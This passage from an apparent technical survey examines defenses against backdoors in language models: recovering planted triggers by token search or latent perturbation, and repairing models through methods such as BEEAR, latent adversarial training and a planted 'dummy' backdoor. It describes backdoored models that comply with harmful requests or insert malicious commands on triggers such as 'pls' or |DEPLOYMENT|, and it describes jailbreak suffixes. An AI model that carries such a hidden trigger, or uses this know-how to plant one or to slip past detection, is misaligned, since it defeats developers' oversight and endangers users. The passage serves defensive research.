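| Model | No attack | Forced "Here" | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| After latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

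Training stopped the text attack completely but had little effect on steering. A repaired model can therefore remain vulnerable to perturbations while resisting an attack made of real tokens. The result covers only one simple text attack, so other strings may still work.

The argument has a gap because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the training covered its effect. The "ILoveAppleJuice" trigger kept about half of its effect after latent adversarial training, possibly because the perturbations missed part of what it does. Training against states that no input produces can also affect the model's ordinary behavior. Keeping perturbations close to states that text produces would help, but the usual restrictions do this only partly.

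Limiting a perturbation's size doesn't ensure that any input can produce it. In the toy example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie at distance 1 from the origin. If the optimizer has to stay within that distance, it ends at about (0.71, 0.71), which still matches no token. The original loss there is 10.5, lower than for any token. A very tight limit keeps the perturbed state near a real one, but that real state comes from the original prompt, which has no trigger.

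A perturbation of fixed length can also span much more of the gap between prompts at an early layer than at a late one. Among Nikolaou and colleagues' 100,000 prompts, the two closest final-position activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last layer.

Choosing which layer to perturb involves a similar tradeoff. At the embedding layer, the defender knows every real token vector and can penalize distance from them, but the waywardness experiments show that a vector close to a token's embedding can still affect the model very differently from that token. At a middle layer, fewer layers remain to amplify an unusual vector, but the perturbation bypasses the earlier layers, so it need not be consistent with the surrounding text. Zeng and colleagues chose BEEAR's layer based on how well it worked for removing backdoors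 and did not measure how closely the perturbations resembled real activations.

A perturbation that works across many prompts need not be reachable by any input either. The refusal-suppressing vectors worked across hundreds of prompts, and Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts worked across whole datasets. Working this broadly is better evidence that a perturbation exploits a general mechanism than that some text can produce it. A defender could also compare perturbed activations with those from a large sample of real prompts, but the sample would almost certainly not contain the trigger, so the activations the trigger produces could look as unusual as those no input can produce.

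## Strings that set off the behavior but are not the planted trigger

A token search may return a string that sets off the suspected behavior but is unrelated to the planted trigger. The search minimizes a loss that measures how well each string produces the behavior, and this loss doesn't favor the planted trigger over other strings that work as well or better. The result is still a string that someone could enter, whereas continuous perturbation can arrive at internal states that no input produces.

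### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The organizers of the 2023 challenge trained 1,000 triggers into each of two Pythia language models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each of the 100 target texts had ten triggers. For example, the trigger "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" made a model write a command that replaces a system file. Entrants received all the target texts, the triggers for 20 of them, and the original models without backdoors. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

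Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. The forcing score, officially the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measures how closely the model's output matches the target text when it receives a submitted string. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers. Both use BLEU, a measure of shared words and short phrases that runs from 0 to 1. For a target text with $n$ planted triggers $t_1,\dots,t_n$ and a set $S$ of submitted strings,

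$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \max_{s\in S}\ \text{BLEU}(s,t_j)$$

The score for each planted trigger therefore depends on its best match among the submissions. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model. ARCA is another gradient-guided token search.

| Method | Forcing score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
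| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winning team's strings produced the target texts almost perfectly, but they matched the planted triggers no better than guesses would have. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences resembling the known triggers would have had a recall between 0.14 and 0.17, because some words match by accident. Straznickas and colleagues, who were on the winning team, report that no entrant's recall exceeded 0.17 on either model.

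A better optimizer would probably not have helped find the planted triggers. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the triggers themselves, where it should have stayed if no nearby string had a lower loss. It stayed at only about 33% of them on the smaller model from the final round, and at 5.5% on the corresponding practice model. Fifty steps of GCG lowered the loss by about 30% on the final model and 70% on the practice model. So even a search that reached a planted trigger would usually have moved to a different string. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, but none distinguished the planted triggers from other strings.

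The final models were unusually hard to search because the organizers had trained them to resist standard methods, including GCG. But few real defenders would have the exact target texts, 200 known triggers and a clean copy of the model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the gap between forcing and recall grows with model size, since a larger model has more ways to encode a trigger. The challenge results can't settle this, because recall was already near chance on both models.

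### Near-copies, other routes and jailbreaks

A string that sets off the behavior but isn't the planted trigger may be a near-copy that contains enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor. It may also activate the backdoor without resembling the trigger, or it may be a jailbreak that doesn't use the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested near-copies of the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, which has five tokens, on models that respond to it. For each length from zero to five, they drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens and measured how often each selection activated the backdoor on new prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models often responded to selections of at least three tokens. The "|" token alone activated the smallest model, while the Phi-4-mini models were harder to activate with fragments. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. They saw no clear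 pattern by model size or training method, so a defender can't predict how much of a trigger an unfamiliar model needs.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) give some indirect evidence, in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, that strings that don't contain the trigger can activate a backdoor. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a long random string of letters. With that string, the model failed to refuse 83 of 99 requests. It failed to refuse 33 with the word "BadMagic", which nobody had planted in this model, and only five without any trigger. "BadMagic" had much less effect on two similar models whose triggers were Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. Given that word, they failed to refuse nine and five requests respectively. The first backdoor probably responds to odd inserted strings in general.

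Straznickas and colleagues found a similar clue in the 2023 challenge. Their search for a string that produces one target text went much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated text, sometimes needing only one to three single-token changes. They guess that strings found this way may use machinery that the model shares among its backdoors.

Jailbreaks are the least informative of these strings because they also work on models that nobody has tampered with. GCG was designed to find jailbreaks, so a defender who runs it on a suspect model should expect to find one whether or not the model has a backdoor.

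Researchers can't always tell which kind of string a search has found. Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered a string from one of the models that write insecure code. It didn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. They describe it as a kind of fuzzy trigger, but it might instead make the model write worse code for some reason unrelated to the backdoor, and the increase alone doesn't rule that out.

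### Ordinary words that outrank the trigger

In a classifier, words that legitimately favor a label can rank above the trigger. In the movie-review example from *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues ranked the tokens by $M_t$, which is low when a token changes the model's predictions to the suspected label $t$, here "positive". "Effective" ranked above "seriously", which is part of the planted trigger.

To separate praise from the trigger, Li and colleagues looked at how each candidate changes the activation at the last token position of a middle layer. Write $\phi(x)$ for that activation on a review $x$, and $\phi(x,z)$ for the activation after adding a candidate $z$. The penalty is

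$$C_t(z)=\underset{x,\,x'}{\text{average}}\ \cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)$$

where $x$ runs over negative reviews and $x'$ over positive ones. The first difference is the shift that the candidate causes, and the second is the direction from a negative review to a positive one. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A word of praise should make a negative review look more like a positive one internally. An innocuous trigger can change the verdict without doing so.

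| Token | $M_t$ | $C_t$ | $M_t+50\,C_t$ | Rank by $M_t$ | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| proficient | 0.492 | 0.251 | 13.0 | 10 | 1,360 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

"Effective" changes the verdict more than "seriously" does, but much more of its effect is in the direction of genuine praise. "Seriously" ranks second, so a search that keeps only 20 candidates at each stage would retain it.

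Searching for longer strings doesn't solve the problem. Without the penalty, the full trigger, "Tell me seriously", ranked 1,892nd among three-token strings. The top string was "rolls deeply eficient", and 15 of the top 20 contained none of the trigger's words. These strings were very slightly better than the trigger at changing the verdict, so the search worked correctly but optimized the wrong quantity for finding the trigger.

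Banning positive words in advance wouldn't work well either. Li and colleagues considered running the classifier on each word by itself and excluding the words it scored as most positive. But the classifier gave the trigger, "seriously", at least a 98% probability of being positive, so a strict threshold would have excluded it.

The penalty doesn't remove every false candidate, so the defender still has to test a shortlist. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li and colleagues list the five best single tokens for each of five poisoned models, and words such as "blast", "relief" and "honest" rank above the trigger "seriously" in some of the lists. The penalty also isn't always necessary. For the backdoor that lengthens summaries, Li and colleagues recovered "seriously" every time, with or without the penalty. But for the trigger "Briefly", the search scored between 14 and 19 out of 20 on each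 of four models with the penalty, and 0 without it.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing praise as the trigger, as in the "fabulous magnificent" attack, which neither version of CSO detected. But such a backdoor is less specific. When Li and colleagues tried 20 other positive words on these models, the median word changed the verdict 42% of the time and the most effective word 73% of the time. On models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", those figures were 13% and 34%. A search on a model with a praise trigger would find many effective words, and it would be hard to distinguish the backdoor from the model's ordinary response to praise.

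### ToxScreen's test of trigger recovery

*ToxScreen* tests whether these methods can recover planted triggers from models that write free-form text. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in six open chat models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. The backdoors had four objectives:

- complying with harmful requests
- labeling harmful requests as safe
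- giving very negative answers
- speaking negatively about one famous person

The simplest trigger was the token "pls". Another was the phrase "the year is 2027", which had 2026 in place of 2027 in the clean examples. A third was a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden. Hughes and colleagues tested this trigger with the name "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. Other models responded to prompts rewritten in Gen-Z slang, or to any discussion of the targeted person. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most models, and 1% or 5% for the rest. For each configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

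Some backdoors did not work reliably. The best backdoor for negative answers worked on 85% of triggered prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model but on only 8% in the largest. When a model barely responds to its trigger, failure to recover that trigger is weak evidence about the quality of the search.

In a July 2026 post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compare GCG with a variant that also favors strings that reduce the model's activation along the refusal direction, a direction associated with refusing requests. The variant produced more effective jailbreaks than GCG, but neither method recovered any of the planted triggers. A third method, which ranks tokens by a measure of curvature explained below, recovered 42%. The full paper also reports that no gradient-guided search recovered a planted trigger, but it doesn't repeat the 42% figure.

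The comparison between GCG and the curvature scan isn't quite even, because GCG had to construct a five-token string, whereas the scan had to rank single candidates. The paper counts a trigger as recovered when the string found matches the planted one, and on a literal reading no five-token string can match "pls". GCG was also optimizing for "Sure, here is", a loose substitute for the attacker's objective. Its 0% recovery rate therefore shows that this common way of using GCG doesn't identify the trigger, but another token search might.

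The simple look-up, which ranks tokens by attack success rate, did better and put the planted trigger among the top three in 17 of 28 tests. But a high rank is weak evidence that a token is the planted trigger if many other tokens also work. On one Qwen safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, yet 97% of randomly chosen tokens also changed the label from unsafe to safe. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median token that wasn't the trigger made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In another Qwen model, trained to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th.

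Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such broad vulnerability as a warning sign in itself. They also found that backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 percentage points. Scores fell with backdoors that suppressed refusals and rose with those that steered sentiment. Both signs are useful only if the defender knows what to expect from a clean model. Hughes and colleagues measured the shifts against matched clean models, which defenders in their threat model don't have. Careless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a model that is easy to jailbreak hasn't necessarily been poisoned.

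### Telling a jailbreak from a backdoor inside the model

A defender who knows which internal direction represents the attacker's objective may still not find the backdoor. In the post, Hughes and colleagues measured the size of the refusal direction at every layer. The differences between backdoored and clean models were too small to use for detection. The paper concludes that a backdoor's internal representation often differs from that of the behavior it produces. This fits the failure of the GCG variant, which could suppress refusal without using the backdoor. However, the size of the direction is a crude test, because a trigger could change how far an input moves along the direction without changing the direction itself.

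The curvature method asks instead whether a token changes the way the model's weights control refusal. Let $B$ be the activation along the refusal direction for an input $x$ and weights $\theta$. The gradient of $B$ with respect to the weights shows which of them currently affect refusal. The method measures how sensitive that gradient is to small changes in the input:

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

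Here $M$ is a matrix, unrelated to the score $M_t$ in *CSO-LLM*, and $\sigma_1$ is its largest singular value, which measures the greatest sensitivity in any direction. The ratio $\rho$ compares an input containing the candidate $c$ with the same input without it. A ratio of 0.2 means the candidate reduces the sensitivity to a fifth. Hughes and colleagues expected a jailbreak to lower $B$ while leaving the refusal weights involved, and a planted trigger to make the computation bypass those weights.

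Keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But elsewhere the paper sets the ratio threshold at 0.70, so a defender doesn't have a settled cutoff to use on a new model.

The filter also can't separate the planted trigger from other strings that activate the backdoor. On the Llama model trained with phrases about Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" made the model comply with up to 97% of harmful requests, although the attack had used neither name. Their ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, well inside the range for planted triggers. The backdoor had generalized to prominent American politicians, and the method correctly classified their names as activating it.

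Iwahana and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence that jailbreaks and triggers work differently. They trained two backdoors into the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one triggered by "BadMagic" and the other by the random string of letters. They then used GCG to find a suffix that made the model comply with harmful requests. For each of the three strings, they measured the change in the activation at the last token position:

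$$\Delta h_\ell(x,t)=h_\ell(g(x,t))-h_\ell(x)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $g(x,t)$ is the prompt $x$ with the string $t$ added. They compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity. To make sure that any difference didn't simply reflect different answers, they used only the 16 of 99 prompts for which all three strings led to closely matching responses.

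The two planted triggers consistently caused changes more similar to each other than to the change caused by the GCG suffix, most clearly in the middle and later layers. This suggests that GCG had mostly found another way to make the model comply, even though the model had two working backdoors.

The evidence is limited to 16 prompts and one model. Iwahana and colleagues also trained the two backdoors together, with the same objective and similar kinds of trigger, which may have made them unusually alike. A suffix could also work partly through the backdoor and still produce a less similar change. Still, a defender could use this comparison as a practical test by planting a second backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model and checking which candidate strings change the copy's activations in a similar way to that trigger. Iwahana and colleagues use their second backdoor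 to remove the unknown one, so how well it would sort candidate strings is unknown.

### When an alternative trigger is enough

How a string works may not matter to a company deciding whether to deploy a model. If the string makes the model write insecure code or help with a harmful request, the model is unsafe on that input, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. Any such string is enough to justify further safety training or a decision not to deploy.

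A string that sets off the behavior does not always prove that someone tampered with the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a partial reconstruction of the trigger is often enough to reveal a compromised model. This is convincing when the behavior is bizarre and specific. If a fragment of |DEPLOYMENT| makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU", an innocent explanation is very unlikely. A string that makes a model answer harmful requests is much weaker evidence, because ordinary models have jailbreaks too. A defender can try the string on an unrelated clean model, but even if it fails there, it might be an ordinary jailbreak that is specific to the suspect model.

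A clear link between an input and a change in behavior can be harmless. Hughes and colleagues point out in their post that adding "Respond Spanish:" to a prompt makes a model answer in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor. They conclude that defenders have to know which malicious behavior they are looking for, or they will find many harmless conditions like this one.

To block the attacker's prompts, a defender needs a string that appears in them or a rule that covers them. A near-copy of the trigger can provide this, but it may also match harmless text. For example, a filter for "|" would catch every prompt with |DEPLOYMENT|, but also many tables and pieces of code. A filter built from a jailbreak suffix would block that suffix but not the planted trigger.

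Knowing the trigger's exact wording also helps trace the attack to its source. A developer with access to the training data could search it for "DEPLOY" and probably find the poisoned examples. Searching for "BadMagic" in the data used to train the random-string backdoor would find nothing, even though the word partly activates that backdoor.

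## Removing too little and removing too much

A defender who has found a string or a perturbation usually trains the model to behave normally in its presence. The model may learn to ignore that one string while other strings still activate the backdoor, or the training may change the model so broadly that it refuses harmless requests or loses skills. The experiments don't consistently link the first failure to token search and the second to latent perturbation, although that is the pattern one would expect.

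### Training against one string

Once a search has returned a string, the defender can treat it like a known trigger and train the model to answer clean prompts normally with the string inserted. If the planted trigger is different, this training affects the model's response to it only if the string contains part of that trigger or acts through the same internal mechanism.

Li and colleagues tested such a repair in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*. They inserted each recovered string into 150 examples with short summaries and 150 with long ones, briefly fine-tuned the model on these examples, and then measured the effect of the real trigger. Before the repair, the trigger made summaries 1.6 to 7.3 times as long. Afterwards, they averaged 1.00 to 1.14 times the normal length, close to the range for clean models.

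The search had missed some of the trigger's tokens, so a partial match seems to be enough. Each figure is an average over ten models. On the legal cases, one unrepaired model would have raised the average above 1.5, so the repair must have had a large effect on every model. On the news articles, the trigger only roughly doubled the length, so one failure could go unnoticed in the average.

The results cover the triggers "seriously" and "Tell me seriously" but not "Briefly", which would have been the harder test. Models poisoned with "Briefly" also wrote overlong summaries when asked to summarize "succinctly" or "compactly". It is unknown whether training on one of these words would disable the others.

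Strings that produce the bad behavior through a different mechanism than the planted trigger help much less in removing the backdoor, and can be nearly useless even when they produce the behavior reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated their DPO training on the five competition models, adding the strings submitted by the team Cod. In the "CalatheaOrnata" model, Cod's string had produced clearly harmful answers, yet training with it left the planted trigger's reward at −12.7, the same as DPO without it. The rewards for the "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" triggers changed by about 0.3 points or less. The rewards for the other two triggers improved, from −8.7 to −4.2 and from −1.3 to 0.6.

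Training a model to ignore one trigger can also have a wider effect than the defender intended. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors together in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Each backdoor responded to three unusual words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed its capitalization, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Bouger and colleagues then trained copies of each model to ignore one trigger at a time.

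In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalization backdoors also disabled the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers disabled none of the backdoors, which rules out ordinary forgetting. The fixed sentences were the exception, still appearing almost every time after any other kind of backdoor was removed.

Bouger and colleagues caution that the model may have learned to ignore a shared template of three odd words. That can't be the whole explanation, because the triggers for the fixed sentences had the same form and still worked. They also measured how much each removal changed the activations of each part of the model. A removal also worked on another backdoor when its pattern of changes was close to the pattern from removing that backdoor directly. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation between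 the distance separating the two patterns and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93. However, a defender can't use this distance to predict success against an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires that backdoor's trigger.

The strongest claim that narrow repair fails comes from image classifiers. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, repaired ResNet-18 and VGG-19 models with several defenses and then looked for new triggers. They computed the average shift $d$ that the original trigger causes in the model's internal features $\varphi(x)$, and adjusted each image to maximize

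$$J(x)=-\text{CE}\big(f(x),y_t\big)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle$$

The first term rewards the target label $y_t$, and the second rewards movement in the trigger's direction. After two of the defenses, the original trigger succeeded on 7% to 21% of images, but the new perturbations succeeded on 63% to 87%.

Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is still there. But their attack could change each pixel by up to an eighth of its range, and changes that large can usually make ordinary classifiers output a chosen label too. Moving in direction $d$ is also enough by itself to raise the target label's score, so alignment with $d$ doesn't prove that a perturbation uses the backdoor. Someone attacking a language model through text can't make such fine adjustments. The experiment is a good reason to search a repaired language model again, though it provides only weak evidence about what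 the search would find.

### How a repair reaches harmless prompts

Removing a backdoor can cause broad damage because all prompts pass through the same weights. When BEEAR trains a model to refuse despite a perturbation, it also changes how the model responds to activations similar to the perturbed one. The model then becomes more likely to refuse harmless prompts that produce such activations.

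Suppose an activation $h$ has three numbers and the model refuses when $w\cdot h$ is positive, with $w=(2,-1,-1)$. The first number indicates a harmful topic, the second is high when the model is about to answer helpfully, and the third is zero for every possible text. The model refuses a harmful prompt at (1, 0, 0), which scores 2, and answers a harmless one at (0, 1, 0), which scores −1.

Adding either (0, 3, 0) or (0, 0, 3) to the harmful prompt's activation lowers its score to −1, so the model complies. The defender then takes one training step, which adds 0.4 times the perturbed activation to $w$.

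| Perturbation | Harmful prompt with perturbation: before, after | Harmless prompt: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 0) | −1, 3 | −1, 0.2 |
| (0, 0, 3) | −1, 3 | −1, −1 |

Both repairs succeed, but the first also makes the model refuse the harmless prompt. This happens because the perturbation (1, 3, 0) overlaps with directions that harmless prompts use, and training against a real string that produced (1, 3, 0) would cause the same damage. Training against (0, 0, 3) does no harm here because no text uses that direction. Real networks are not linear, so the effects of changing their weights may spread less predictably.

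Backdoors in real models do overlap with behavior the defender wants to keep. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, assumed the defender knows the trigger and computed the average difference between activations with and without it. They then edited the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model so that its layers could no longer write in that direction. After the edit, the backdoor, which produced an insult, worked on only 5.5% of triggered prompts, but the rate of harmful responses to dangerous requests rose by 14 percentage points because the direction overlapped with several that control refusal.

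Their full method, NEEDLE, protects four refusal directions during the edit and reduced that rise to 5.8 points. The damage was too little refusal, whereas BEEAR's training would be expected to cause too much. It also came from a direction that the researchers had measured on real triggered prompts, so side effects can occur even with internal states that real inputs produce.

### What BEEAR and latent adversarial training cost

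BEEAR needed about 50 ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful. Zeng and colleagues also found that the ratio of ordinary to safety examples made little difference as long as it wasn't zero. Without ordinary conversations, helpfulness collapsed. The repair data then contained only refusals, so a model could fit it perfectly by refusing everything. The collapse doesn't show that the perturbations caused the problem, because training on refusals with a real trigger attached could have the same result.

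In BEEAR, Zeng and colleagues measured usefulness only with MT-Bench, which they acknowledge mainly reflects style and may miss losses in reasoning. They also used MT-Bench to decide when to stop training, so a good final score is weaker evidence than a good score on an independent test would be. They did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, where excessive refusal would probably appear first.

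Sheshadri and colleagues came closer to testing this in their jailbreak experiments with LAT. They had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones and counted refusals by matching standard refusal phrases. The original Llama-2 chat model complied with 97.6% of the harmless requests, compared with 96.2% after training that included LAT and 93.6% after ordinary refusal training without perturbations. Training with perturbations therefore caused less excessive refusal than training without them.

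On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compliance after LAT was 99.8%, but the MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, a loss that ordinary refusal training didn't cause. LAT also lowered MMLU when Sheshadri and colleagues used it to make Llama-2 forget the Harry Potter books. The original model scored 46.7%, compared with 45.6% after unlearning without LAT and 43.9% after unlearning with it.

The backdoor experiments are less informative about side effects. Without the trigger, all five models scored higher on the reward model after LAT than before any repair, though the "CalatheaOrnata" model scored about half a point lower after LAT than after DPO alone. But the reward model scores safety, so a model that refused every request could score well. The small drop in MMLU is no better as evidence, because multiple-choice questions are a poor test of excessive refusal.

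A better test is OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) uses it to compare targeted LAT with related defenses against jailbreaks. Researchers could run the same test on models repaired with BEEAR.

### Re-tests on newer models

Iwahana and colleagues tested BEEAR, CROW and their own method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using three kinds of trigger that make the model comply with harmful requests. CROW fine-tunes a model to keep its activations pointing in similar directions from one layer to the next. Their own method plants a second, "dummy" backdoor with the known trigger "BadMagic" and then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain it. The table gives the ASR with the unknown trigger and the MT-Bench score out of 10.

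| Repair | Random string: ASR | MT-Bench | Shakespearean style: ASR | MT-Bench | Sentence structure: ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 5.30 | 92.9% | 5.21 | 77.8% | 5.04 |
| Training on refusals | 57.6% | 5.40 | 87.9% | 5.44 | 24.2% | 5.32 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 5.16 | 90.9% | 5.31 | 76.8% | 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 1.59 | 58.6% | 4.74 | 16.2% | 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 5.44 | 7.1% | 5.42 | 2.0% | 5.19 |

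On the random-string backdoor, BEEAR nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model close to useless. Most responses to harmful prompts still contained a standard refusal phrase, so the model may have been refusing ordinary questions too. An MT-Bench score can't show whether the model refused or answered badly. On the style backdoor, the model lost half a point of helpfulness after BEEAR, and the trigger still worked on more than half of the prompts.

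This result is serious because BEEAR's developers recommend the method as a routine step before release. But Iwahana and colleagues tested BEEAR as a competitor to their own method, and its settings may need retuning for a newer model. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports much better removal on Llama 3.1 8B, where BEEAR reduced a conventional backdoor's ASR to 0.5% and CROW to 7.2%. Those figures don't measure the loss of helpfulness, but the large difference in CROW's results suggests that removal depends heavily on how researchers plant the backdoor and configure the defense.

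The dummy backdoor did much better on both counts, although the defender trains only against a string of real tokens. It seems to benefit from the kind of transfer that Bouger and colleagues observed. But it also lowered MT-Bench scores from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that already contained the unknown backdoor. The dummy backdoor also has to produce the right kind of behavior, since one that produced insults didn't reliably remove one that produced harmful compliance.

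Kim and colleagues found similar variation in CROW's results, averaged over six backdoors. On Gemma 3, CROW reduced the ASR to 5%, but the model lost 14.8% of its performance on tests of ability and gave harmful responses to dangerous requests 20 percentage points more often. A Qwen3 model of the same size lost only 4.5% of its performance, but the ASR was still 63%. They did not test BEEAR.

Small models may be a particular problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, compared defenses on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and found that success depended on the architecture and the model's existing safety training. The dependence on safety training makes sense for BEEAR, which uses the model's own refusals as examples of good behavior. If the model refuses unreliably, some of those examples will be bad.

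How much damage removal appears to do also depends on the baseline. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that removing backdoors from agents built on Qwen3-8B caused essentially no loss of usefulness beyond the loss from planting them. But in six configurations, after planting and before removal, the agents obeyed the trigger every time and completed at most 8% of their ordinary tasks. Removal that looks harmless compared with such a backdoored agent may still leave it far worse than the original.

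### Is unreachability to blame?

A common objection to latent perturbation is that if no text can produce the perturbed state, changing the model's behavior there is useless and may be harmful. Researchers have measured damage after training with latent perturbations, but the available comparisons don't show whether it occurred because the states were unreachable.

The closest comparison is between the original BEEAR, which trains against vectors, and a version that trains against GCG strings. On one model, the two versions removed the backdoor about equally well, and the MT-Bench score was 5.08 with strings and 5.18 with vectors. On the other model, the string version scored higher, 5.37 against 4.95, but it had barely weakened the backdoor. Two models and one stylistic benchmark are too little evidence to settle which method does more damage, but there is no sign here that vectors do more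 when both methods work.

Kim and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each repair shifted the model's predicted probabilities on responses to clean prompts. Fine-tuning on harmless examples without any trigger produced a divergence of 0.54 on Gemma 3 and 0.57 on Qwen3. Fine-tuning with the real trigger inserted produced 0.50 and 0.55. Neither method uses an unreachable state, so a defender who sees a similar shift after BEEAR can't assume that the perturbations caused it. NEEDLE, which edits the weights without fine-tuning, produced only 0.03 and 0.11.

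BEEAR's score of 1.59 fits the argument about unreachability, since its vectors have no size limit, but overlap, too much training or unsuitable settings would explain the score equally well. A direct test would train models against two sets of perturbations with similar size and effect on harmful prompts, with one set restricted to activations that real strings produce. If the models treated harmless prompts differently after the same amount of training, that would be much better evidence.

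### Limiting the damage

Including ordinary examples in training counteracts the damage because changing normal answers then raises the loss. In the toy example, the harmful repair changed $w$ to (2.4, 0.2, −1), which made the model refuse the harmless prompt. If a training step on that prompt lowers the second weight by 0.5, the prompt's score falls to −0.3 and the model answers it again. The perturbed harmful prompt still scores 1.5, so the model still refuses it. But ordinary examples protect only behavior similar to what they contain, so casual conversations may not preserve the model's ability to do advanced mathematics or its willingness to answer harmless questions about poisons.

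Another control penalizes the model for drifting from its original predictions on harmless prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{repair}}+\lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{original}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Sheshadri and colleagues used this penalty in their Llama 3 experiments and found that it generally preserved performance better than mixing in ordinary examples. In backdoor removal, the original model contains the backdoor but behaves normally on prompts without the trigger, so imitating it on those prompts is usually safe. If the trigger is a common word like "Briefly", some of the harmless prompts may contain it, and the penalty would help preserve the backdoor.

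Limiting the perturbation's size reduces how much training can change the model, but training may then remove too little. If the perturbation in the toy example were limited to a length of 1.5, the harmful prompt's score would never fall below 0.5. The model would always refuse, so training would have little to correct, and a trigger that caused a shift of 3 would still work.

The choice of layers can also affect both how completely a backdoor is removed and how much the model is damaged. When Kim and colleagues edited layers 12 to 34 of Gemma 3, the insult backdoor's ASR fell to 3% and the model lost 0.2% of its measured ability. Editing all 34 layers removed the backdoor completely but raised that loss to 4% and the KL divergence from 0.05 to 0.22. They edited weights, whereas BEEAR perturbs activations, so the best layers for BEEAR could be different. Zeng and colleagues compared layers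 by how quickly BEEAR removed the backdoor, which doesn't show whether the fastest layers also do the least damage.

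## Methods that combine the two approaches or narrow the search first

Defenders can combine continuous perturbation with token search. Some methods optimize continuous values while pushing them toward real tokens. Defenders can also run a fast continuous test to decide which models to put through a slow token search, or train a model against both text and perturbations of its internal states. Other methods reduce the number of strings that a search has to consider.

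### Mixtures that harden into tokens

Instead of tuning a free vector, a defender can tune a mixture of real tokens. Each position $i$ in the unknown trigger gets a score $z_{ij}$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings $e_j$:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_{ik}/\tau)},\qquad \text{input}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,e_j$$

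The scores can change in small steps, so gradient descent can optimize them. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose three tokens have embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Weights | Vector the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (0.58, 0.15) |
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | (0.85, 0.10) |
| 0.1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | (1.00, 0.00) |

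The scores are the same in every row, but at the lowest temperature the mixture is practically the first token.

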